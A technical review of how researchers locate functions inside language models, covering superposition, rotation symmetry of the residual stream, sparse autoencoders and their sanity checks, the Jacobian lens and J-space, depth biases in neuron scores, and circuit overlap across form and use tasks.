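Han and colleagues selected feed-forward neurons, and AlKhamissi and colleagues selected coordinates of the residual stream. Both choices assume that a model's specialised parts line up with the individual numbers the network computes, but they may not. Suppose a model represents whether a noun is plural along a single direction in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, and that the direction has an equal component of 1/64 along each of them. A researcher who examined the coordinates one at a time would find a faint trace of plurality in all of them, but could capture it in one number by measuring along the direction. Whether plurality counts as localised therefore depends on whether the network is described by its coordinates or by directions like this one.

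### More features than coordinates

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "is a country". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". With $f_j$ for the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ for its strength,

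$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where most of the strengths are zero on any one input. Superposition is the case in which the number of features $m$ is larger than the number of coordinates.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart.

| Feature present | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Coordinate 1 responds to all three features and coordinate 2 to two of them. The network can still separate the features by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting negative results to zero. When only B is present, the products are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so only B remains. When A and B are both present, each gives 0.5 and C gives −1, so the network recovers the right pair at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the network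 recovers none of them. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and these interfere much less.

Methods that examine single coordinates can mislead in this example. Suppose B is present in every sentence and C in every string of non-words. The language localizer compares absolute activations, which for both features are 0.5 on coordinate 1 and 0.87 on coordinate 2. It would therefore find no selective unit, although the direction of B separates the two sets perfectly. Ablation can also mislead. Zeroing coordinate 1 erases A but leaves B and C readable at 0.75, so the coordinate looks dedicated to A even though it responds to all three features. Zeroing coordinate 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable.

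### Whether a stream coordinate is a unit at all

The non-linear function gives feed-forward neurons some claim to be natural units. (One can reorder them within a layer, but each remains the same neuron.) Coordinates of the residual stream have no such claim. Take any rotation matrix $R$ and replace the stream $h$ with $Rh$. Then replace every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream with $W_{\text{in}}R^T$, and every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it with $RW_{\text{out}}$. Since $R^TR$ is the identity,

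$$(W_{\text{in}}R^T)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

and every head and feed-forward network receives exactly the input it received before. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because a rotation preserves the stream's length, and one can first move the steps that treat coordinates individually into the neighbouring matrices. The rotated model gives the same output for every text.

A localizer would nevertheless rank the rotated model's units differently. Suppose the example unit, with a $t$ of 10.95, is paired with a second unit that has the same spread but no preference for sentences. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees leaves the model's behavior unchanged but replaces the one strongly selective unit with two weaker ones, each with a $t$ of about 7.7. This calculation assumes that the second unit varies independently of the first, and it ignores the step that takes absolute values.

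In trained models, though, some coordinates stand out from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. As a result, training a rotated network and then undoing the rotation gives a different model from training the original, whereas plain gradient descent would give the same model. The researchers confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors.

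These coordinates stand out mainly for their size, and the largest are the outliers that the objection to zeroing selected units is based on. Caples and Neuhaus, who followed up this work, point out that theory predicts similar values for all coordinates. *Basic facts about language model internals*, a set of measurements by the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that the same few outliers recur through the stream. A large coordinate may be important to the network without representing anything a person could name.

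The experiments with stream coordinates therefore support less than their wording suggests. If zeroing 1,310 coordinates ruins a model's grammar, the model depended on something in those coordinates. But the claim that language occupies 1% of the model's units depends on the choice of coordinates, and an equivalent model could have a different percentage. A useful control would be to rotate the stream at random, then repeat the selection and ablation. If the effect were much more selective in the original coordinates than in the rotated ones, that would be evidence that training had aligned language with them. If the effects were similar, the original coordinates would be only a convenient way to sample the stream.

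### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, one can try to learn the directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, and its decoder adds up the dictionary vectors in proportion to them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

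Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty should make the dictionary vectors line up with features. In the two-dimensional example, describing B as −0.5 along one axis and 0.87 along the other gives a penalty of 1.37, the sum of the absolute values. Describing B as one unit along its own direction gives a penalty of 1. Newer versions drop the penalty and directly fix the number of active entries, called L0.

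Each dictionary entry, or latent, has an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call the latents "features". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve that word for the concepts a latent may capture. Their usage is clearer because critics dispute whether latents capture the model's features.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a small transformer and found latents that responded to DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers later trained dictionaries on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Each dictionary describes activations from one place in the network, so finding a latent for DNA identifies both a direction and a layer. A dictionary for layer 12 can't show whether the same feature exists at layer 20.

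### Features that span layers

A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward network from its input, where a sparse autoencoder would reconstruct the input itself. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output at that layer and all later ones. With $z^{(k)}$ for the latents that read at layer $k$, the predicted feed-forward output at layer $l$ is

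$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)} z^{(k)}$$

Training reduces the prediction error at all layers together while keeping the latents sparse. In a 32-layer model, a latent that reads at layer 10 has 23 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 10 to 32. Because it reads at one layer and writes to many, it can't be assigned to a single layer.

Researchers at Anthropic used transcoder latents to draw graphs of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular outputs, and proposed mechanisms for multi-step reasoning and for planning. The graphs describe a substitute network in which the transcoder replaces the feed-forward networks. If several of the original blocks each recompute the same thing, the transcoder may represent this as a single latent that acts across those blocks. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network and has to be tested by intervening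 on that network. The researchers could explain the model's behavior on only some of the prompts they examined.

### How far to trust a learned dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the right dictionary size and L0.

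When all features were equally common, three of the four types reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems true of language models, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct well even when it is largely wrong.

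Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, since real features are also correlated. But their data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions. The dictionaries they trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so having this many active features doesn't by itself make recovery impossible.

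No one knows the true features of a real model, so the Gemma experiments compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that were partly random. One version froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder vectors. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder vector move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. The reconstruction scores below are for JumpReLU autoencoders, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK autoencoders. Editing means changing one attribute of a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

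| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The baselines scored 0.87 on how well a written description predicts when a latent activates, compared with 0.90 for trained dictionaries. They scored 0.69 on detecting a concept from a single latent, compared with 0.72 for trained dictionaries.

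The main result, that random baselines match trained dictionaries, depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, whose decoder can still learn a lot. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that value, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

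At one sparsity level, a completely frozen decoder and the trained one both scored 0.70 on the single-latent test. This result matters most for localisation, because a researcher would locate a concept in a dictionary by picking the latent that best separates two sets of texts. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will separate the sets by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries as such, and they didn't test transcoders.

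Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a reason why training can favour the wrong directions. Suppose an autoencoder may use only one latent per input, and feature X sometimes occurs alone and sometimes with feature Y, whose direction is at right angles to X's. A latent that points along X reconstructs X perfectly when it is alone, but leaves a squared error of 1 when both features are present. A latent halfway between X and Y leaves no error when both are present and an error of 0.5 when X is alone. If Y accompanies X more than a third of the time, the halfway latent has the lower average error.

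The same effect appeared in a simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features. This dictionary's error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so training leads away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low. Features that rarely occur together get mixed in with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. When L0 was too high, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

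In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, dictionaries worked best for detecting concepts at an L0 of around 200, but many publicly available dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The best value probably isn't the same for every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that, at an L0 of 750, some latents were active too often and others too rarely.

A wrong choice of L0 is unlikely to explain the results with random baselines, because Korznikov and colleagues tried values from 80 to 320 and some of their dictionaries described the same layer of the same model. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same data also differ depending on their random starting point. A latent therefore specifies a location only within one particular dictionary. Ablating it removes a direction from the model, and if that direction mixes several features, the ablation will damage all of them. This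 makes it less surprising that MIB found latents no better than the original coordinates at isolating a model's intermediate variables.

Some features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work that found concepts arranged in a circle, which requires at least two dimensions.

### A function assigned to a set of directions

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later in the text, rather than learning a dictionary that reconstructs activations. They proposed that these directions carry the intermediate results a model uses in flexible reasoning. The title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscience account in which many specialised processes share a small amount of information by broadcasting it.

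Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final state at the same token and all later ones. It averages this over token positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the final matrix $W_U$ gives one direction per vocabulary token. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to make a word available from the use of that word in one context.

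The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these directions can span the entire stream, and naming their span as the location would not narrow it down. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of points that can be built from a small number of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In the three-feature example, the directions of A, B and C span the whole plane, but they cover only three rays if just one can be used at a time. The J-space, to which the function is assigned, is therefore not a subspace in the strict mathematical sense, though it is very like one.

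In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the directions give readable words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Earlier layers give mostly noise, and in later layers the top word is the next token. Within this range, around 25 directions are active at a typical position, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

These boundaries could be artefacts of the lens, which has to summarise more layers the earlier it starts. To check the lower boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' token vectors, gradually changed the proportions, and measured the activations. In early layers, the activation changed gradually. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country and then switched abruptly to that for the other. Something does change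 at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain readable content in a form that the lens misses.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction is unlikely to already contain some of the answer "8", because swapping the answers' own directions only took effect at later layers.

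Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a J-space part, with about 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

| Part swapped | Trials with the expected new answer |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
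| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space components held at their normal values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. A similar experiment tested whether a model could name an item it had been told to think of. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the J-space was held fixed. The naming result is weaker evidence, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model produces, and holding a word's direction fixed at every layer comes close to holding its final score fixed. In the reasoning experiment, the researchers held the unspoken concept fixed rather than the answer, so the drop to 6% isn't built into the method in the same way.

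Other swaps left the output unchanged in some tasks. After a model had read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer when it was asked to name the passage's language, or to name an author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but it is a good example of a model using the same information through a set of directions in one task and without them in another.

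Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero and performance on translation and summarisation fell sharply, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions were almost unaffected. The researchers describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but they can't yet predict which kind a new task will depend on, so the description is hard to refute.

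Some attention heads copy J-space directions from one token to another especially strongly and accurately. Gurnee and colleagues compared them with the heads that best copied a randomly rotated version of the same directions, which preserves the angles between them. The heads for the real directions scored much higher. The localizer studies lack this kind of rotation control. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of the heads that copy J-space directions, the rate at which the model reported an inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate. A function assigned to directions can therefore also depend on particular components.

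The lens captures this function only approximately. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. In the early part of the band, feed-forward networks amplified some sparse autoencoder latents even more than they amplified the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that those latents may be closer to the model's representation.

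The researchers work at Anthropic and tested the company's own models, so independent work is especially valuable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model. Anthropic also published invited comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, Dehaene and Naccache, helped to develop the neuroscientific theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they disclose that the report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not fully independent.

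### What a claim has to state about its units

A claim that a function is localised or distributed has to specify the kind of unit, because the same model can represent plurality along one direction and spread it over 4,096 coordinates. The claim also has to describe the units in enough detail for someone else to find the same ones, and it needs a comparison suited to that kind of unit.

| Unit | Details to state | Suitable comparison |
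|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neuron | Layer; activation before or after the non-linear function | Random neurons with similar activation sizes |
| Stream coordinate | Block; whether the set includes outliers | The same selection after a random rotation |
| Fitted direction | Layer; data and method used to fit it | A direction fitted to shuffled labels |
| Dictionary latent | Layers read and written; dictionary size, L0, training data and random seed | A dictionary with random, frozen parts |
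| Sparse set of directions | Range of layers; how many may be active at once | The same number of random directions |

The number of units means little without a rule for counting them. The 1,310 coordinates in the language localizer example come to about 41 per block and are the same for every text. The J-space has only about 25 active directions at a position, but they change from token to token and come from a list as long as the vocabulary, so the number used over a whole text is very large.

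Units also differ in how much freedom they give the researcher. In a block with 4,096 coordinates, choosing the best coordinate is a choice among 4,096 options, but fitting a direction requires setting 4,096 numbers. A fitted direction will usually look more selective on the data used to fit it, even if the model has no special direction for the function, so researchers need to test it on new data before comparing it with a neuron.

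## Whether place and function pick out the same parts

Two hypothetical changes to a network help show how far identifying its parts by location can agree with identifying them by response. Neither change alters the network's output for any text.

### Two changes that leave the output alone

The first change reorders the neurons in one feed-forward network. Neuron 42 moves to position 917 and takes its input weights and its output vector with it. With $P$ for the matrix that does the reordering,

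$$(W_{\text{out}}P^T)\,f(PW_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{out}}P^TP\,f(W_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{out}}\,f(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

The first step works because the non-linear function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before applying $f$ gives the same result as reordering them afterward. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes this symmetry for networks that use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

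ReLU networks also allow rescaling. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output vector doubles the neuron's activation but leaves the network's output unchanged. This would move the neuron up in a ranking by raw activation, but not in one by Welch's $t$, which ignores scale.

The second change inserts an empty block after block 10 of a 32-block model. All the matrices in the new block that write to the residual stream are zero, so it adds nothing. The old block 11 becomes block 12 but receives exactly the same input as before.

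| Way of naming a part | Neurons reordered | Empty block inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer number | Same | Changes for every later block |
| Relative depth | Same | Changes slightly for every block except the last |
| Component type | Same | Same |
| Index within the layer | Changes | Same |
| Response to chosen inputs | Same | Same |

Relative depth does better than layer number only if the insertion is small. Inserting one empty block moves the old block 11 from 34% to 36% of the way through the network, but inserting 32 would move it to 67%. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a function has the same relative depth in two models, and any regularity has to come from training.

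The second change, inserting an empty block, can also alter the result of functional-signature mapping. AlKhamissi and colleagues treat every coordinate of the stream after every block as a unit, so an empty block after block 10 adds 4,096 units that exactly copy those of block 10. The total rises from 131,072 to 135,168 units, and the top 1% from 1,310 to 1,351. If 100 of the originally selected units came from block 10, their copies also qualify, and 59 of the lowest-ranked units drop out even though no unit's response has changed.

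The problem is different for feed-forward neurons. Those in the empty block can still have input weights, so some may respond strongly to sentences. A localizer would select them, although their output vectors are zero and removing them would have no effect.

### What "same place" can mean in two models

A neuron's index means nothing outside its own model, because a layer's neurons can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing what the model computes. Layer number is little better for comparing models of different depths. Relative depth has some empirical support, since Csordás and colleagues found that layers of two Qwen models matched best at the same relative depth.

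A part can also be located by its position in a chain of parts that depend on one another. An induction head, for example, must come later than the previous-token head it depends on. Inserting an empty block changes the layer numbers of the heads but not their order or the connection between them. This position is more informative than a layer number, but researchers can find it only after working out part of the mechanism.

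Every transformer can be divided by component type, and type seems related to function. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked units by how consistently they contributed to their own layer's output on maths problems, Python problems and general Wikipedia text. The units were the values just before the output matrix in both attention and feed-forward networks. They selected the top 1% in each layer for each kind of text. Of the attention units selected for any kind of text, 26.4% were selected for all three, compared with 8.5% of the feed-forward units.

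Wang and colleagues suggest that attention units are more often reusable across domains. It may also be that a few attention units make a large and nearly constant contribution whatever the text is. They would then appear in all three sets, but this would not show that they do anything for maths or code. Either way, the type of component predicts how specific its selected units will look.

### Where selected units fall across depth

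If units with the same signature were at the same depth in every model, a layer name could stand in for a functional one. AlKhamissi and colleagues chart the depth of their language units in two ways. For five models, they show the percentage of each layer's units that belong to the top 1%. For all 18, they calculate a selectivity index for each layer by adding up $1-p$ for the units that show a significant difference between sentences and non-words, then dividing by the number of units in the layer. Each of these significant units has a $p$ below 0.05 and so adds between 0.95 and 1, which makes the index nearly equal to the share of the layer's units that show a significant difference.

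The two measures can disagree. A layer where most coordinates respond slightly more to sentences has a high index, but it may contain none of the top 1%. Neither measure identifies the block that produced the selectivity. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't single out a preferred depth in their discussion. They consider it an advantage to select units from the whole network, rather than from one chosen layer as in earlier comparisons with brain data, because this makes different models comparable.

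A different functional signature does point to a particular depth in the network. In *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for units sensitive to sentence structure in Chinese versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used frequency tagging, which depends on text with a regular rhythm. If every phrase is two tokens long and every sentence four, a unit that responds at the end of each sentence peaks every four tokens, and a researcher can detect it from that frequency alone. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the units' activations followed syntactic depth after controlling for length.

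They found 1,337 such units in Llama 2 (0.39% of the total) and 1,681 in Llama 3 (0.37%), with a higher density in the deeper layers. They don't define "unit" in their conference abstract, but the units are probably feed-forward neurons, because the Llama 3 percentage implies a total of about 454,000, close to the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the 8-billion-parameter version.

Ablating these units lowered accuracy on a Chinese reading test towards chance, while ablating random units from the same layers did no significant harm. Matching the layers is an important improvement on the usual random control. If the selected units are mostly deep and the random ones come from all layers, a difference in damage may only show that deep layers are more fragile. Matching removes that explanation, but it doesn't control for units with unusually large activations.

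The depth of the selected units can also depend on what comes before the test sentence. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages. They used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from BLiMP to select grammar units inside the attention and feed-forward networks. With the English sentence alone, the number of grammar units peaked at layers 5 to 7. When a translation into the other language came first, the peak moved to layers 10 and 11.

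Issam and colleagues conclude that the translation makes the network resolve grammar later. But the translation was always of the grammatical sentence. If the French for "She bought this lamp" comes before both "She bought this lamp" and "She bought this lamps", only the first sentence fully matches the French. Units that compare a sentence with its translation would therefore distinguish the two, just as units that respond to grammar would. So some of the late units may have a different function from the middle ones, rather than the same function in a new place. Either way, a researcher who had mapped grammar with isolated sentences would have the wrong layers for a bilingual text.

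### How a score can favour late layers

A concentration of units in deep layers can also come from the way researchers score them. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens when the score is the neuron's direct push towards the final answer,

$$a_j\,(w_j \cdot g)$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ its output vector and $g$ the direction in the stream that raises the logit of the answer. A neuron in the last layers adds its vector just before the final matrix reads the stream. An early neuron's vector usually has its effect through later blocks, which can turn it into something else. For example, an early neuron might mark the subject as plural, and a later block might use this to promote "are". The early neuron's output doesn't have to point towards "are", so its score could be near zero even if the model would write "is" without it.

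The score can also overstate the effect of early components. Wang and colleagues cite an example from Janiak and colleagues, who found that later components in a four-layer model erase what some earlier heads have written. The score still credits those heads with a direct effect that never reaches the output.

*RACE* bases its argument on earlier studies and does not test for this bias. The argument applies only to direct effects. If a researcher ablates or patches a neuron and runs the rest of the network, the measured effect includes what later blocks do with the neuron's output, so an early neuron can score as highly as a late one.

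To avoid the bias, RACE measures each neuron against the output of its own layer. With $\Delta$ for everything the feed-forward network adds to the stream at a token, the score at that token is

$$e_j = a_j\,\frac{w_j \cdot \Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \sum_j e_j = \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

A neuron ranks highly if this value is large on average and varies little over many tokens. The scores still depend on depth because, by the second equation, they add up to the length of the layer's output, so the average score in a layer with $N$ neurons is $\lVert\Delta\rVert/N$. Suppose an early layer and a late one have 10,000 neurons each, with outputs of length 5 and 50. The average scores are 0.0005 and 0.005. The top of a network-wide ranking would be mostly late neurons, even if the neurons in both layers contributed equal shares of their own layer's output.

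In Qwen3-4B, high scores were concentrated in the later layers, similarly for maths and code. Wang and colleagues therefore selected a fixed number of neurons from each layer. This ensures that early layers are represented, but it also fixes the distribution of selected neurons across layers in advance, so the method can't provide evidence that a function belongs to particular layers.

Welch's $t$ doesn't have this bias because it doesn't depend on scale, but a frequency score that depends on the size of a unit's fluctuations would. Yang and colleagues don't mention a correction for activation size in their abstract, so part of the concentration they report in deep layers could come from the score.

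### Circuits that share few parts

To test whether a kind of task has its own place in a network, researchers can find the parts that each task needs and compare them. Hanna and colleagues did this with ten tasks in five models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. Five tasks test whether the model gets the form of language right, and five test whether it can use language to reason, follow a situation or recall a fact. They call these formal and functional tasks, but this report calls them form tasks and use tasks to avoid confusion with functional signatures.

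| Kind | Task | Example, with the expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are |
| Form | Pronoun gender | The heroine went home because → she |
| Form | "Never" or "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has → never |
| Form | Word categories | Roses are a type of → flower |
| Form | Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults |
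| Use | Indirect object identification | Mary and John went to the store; John gave milk to → Mary |
| Use | Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the → apple |
| Use | Coloured objects | An orange textbook, a red puzzle … What colour is the textbook? → orange |
| Use | Later years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or higher |
| Use | Capitals | France, whose capital → Paris |

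They also included a reversed version of the last task, which asks for the country.

The experiment had four steps.

1. For each task, take 500 examples, each with a second input that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet".
2. Estimate the effect of every connection between heads and feed-forward networks, using attribution patching with integrated gradients.
3. Rank the connections by the size of the effect, whether it helps or hurts the answer. Keep the smallest number of top connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when all the others carry their values from the second input. These connections are the circuit.
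4. Compare every pair of circuits, first by the connections they share and then by running each circuit on the other's task.

For the first comparison, Hanna and colleagues divided the number of connections the two circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. For the second, they measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit preserves.

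| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two form tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two use tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Form tasks share few connections with each other or with use tasks. If grammar had a place of its own in these models, they should share few with use tasks but many with each other. Grouping the tasks by their overlaps didn't separate form tasks from use tasks. It put together the two versions of the capitals task, which have an overlap of 0.43, and the three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects, which have an average overlap of 0.27.

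These overlap values understate how much the circuits share, because the circuits differ in size. On average, the agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections and the coloured-objects circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap would be only 0.24. Two random circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.006, so values above 0.1 are far above chance.

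Much of the sharing involves feed-forward networks. Every feed-forward network was in every circuit, and the connections common to all the circuits nearly all linked one feed-forward network to another, at all depths. This counts against the idea that tasks share early layers for reading the input and then go separate ways. When Hanna and colleagues excluded this "MLP backbone", the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. (They must have excluded more than the connections common to all circuits. If those made up half of every circuit, no overlap could have been below a third.)

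The overlap between the two kinds of task could also arise because the use tasks are written as sentences. To test this, the study added two use tasks without sentences, a sum in symbols (in Llama-3 only) and repeating random tokens. Their overlap with the form tasks averaged 0.09, not much less than that of the other use tasks, so the sentence format doesn't explain the overlap.

Measured by cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind, and grouping the tasks by this measure put all the form tasks together. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs. But a typical form circuit preserved only 11% of performance on another form task, little more than a use circuit would have preserved. The evidence therefore favours some shared mechanism over a common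 grammar module.

### Why shared parts and shared ability can come apart

Overlap counts every connection equally, but connections differ greatly in their effects. Suppose a task depends on 15 connections. One contributes 50% of performance, another 20%, a third 10%, two more 5% each, and the remaining ten 1% each. If a second task's circuit includes only the two strongest, it shares 2 of the 15 connections and preserves 70% of performance on the first task. If it includes only the ten weakest, it shares 10 of the 15 but preserves 10% of performance.

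This example assumes that the effects add up, but they don't when one component depends on another. If a head has to move information to the last token before a feed-forward network can use it, a circuit without the head gets no benefit from the feed-forward network, however much else it shares with the other circuit. Redundancy has the opposite effect. Two circuits can use different heads that do the same job, so either circuit may be enough for both tasks.

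Hanna and colleagues also note that a circuit for one task may do better on another task because it leaves out connections that lower the score there. They still consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it gives more weight to connections that matter more, whereas overlap is closer to what researchers measure in brain scans.

The low faithfulness scores seem to conflict with the experiment by Han and colleagues, in which removing the neurons for one task also harmed other tasks in the same domain. But suppose two tasks need 20 parts each and share three. A removal test on the first task's parts also removes three that the second needs, which can be enough to make the second task fail. A circuit test keeps only the first task's parts, so the second task has just three of its 20 and fails too. A removal test can therefore show strong sharing where a circuit test shows almost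 none. Model size may also contribute to the difference, since Han and colleagues tested much larger models.

Hanna and colleagues note that a threshold other than 85% could change the circuit results. Some models also did poorly on some tasks, which makes their circuits for those tasks hard to interpret. OLMo, for example, got 42% of the entity-tracking questions right.

### Whether the same neurons recur across training runs

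Developers can train the same architecture on the same data twice, with different random starting weights. Because of the reordering symmetry, neuron 42 in one run is no more likely to match neuron 42 in the other run than to match any other neuron in that layer. To look for its counterpart, researchers have to compare how the neurons respond to the same inputs.

Kutomanov proposes recording which inputs in a sample activate each neuron. If one neuron is active on inputs 1 to 4 and another on inputs 2 to 5, they share three of the five inputs that activate either one, so their similarity is 0.6. An algorithm then pairs the neurons of two layers to maximize their total similarity. It gives every neuron a partner even if the two networks have nothing in common, so a pairing is evidence of recurrence only to the extent that the partners are more similar than expected by chance.

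The most direct measurement suggests that few neurons recur across training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, using 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. The other neurons' functions may still have been present in the other models. If features are directions, two models could represent the same feature with different mixtures of neurons, and comparing single neurons would not find it.

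Larger structures seem to recur across models. Induction heads appear in many models, and Issam and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which two separately trained models, each for a different language, developed similar circuits for indirect object identification. Relations between tasks can recur too. Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks use many of the same mechanisms in GPT-2 medium. Hanna and colleagues found the same relation in larger models, although components can't be matched between the models by position.

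Issam and colleagues also counted the grammar neurons that their own bilingual models shared, for all 105 pairs of first languages. When English came late in training, models whose first languages had more similar syntax shared more neurons. The correlation between the number of shared neurons and syntactic distance reached −0.37 when a translation came before the test sentence. As a baseline, they used the overlap between untrained models with the same random seeds.

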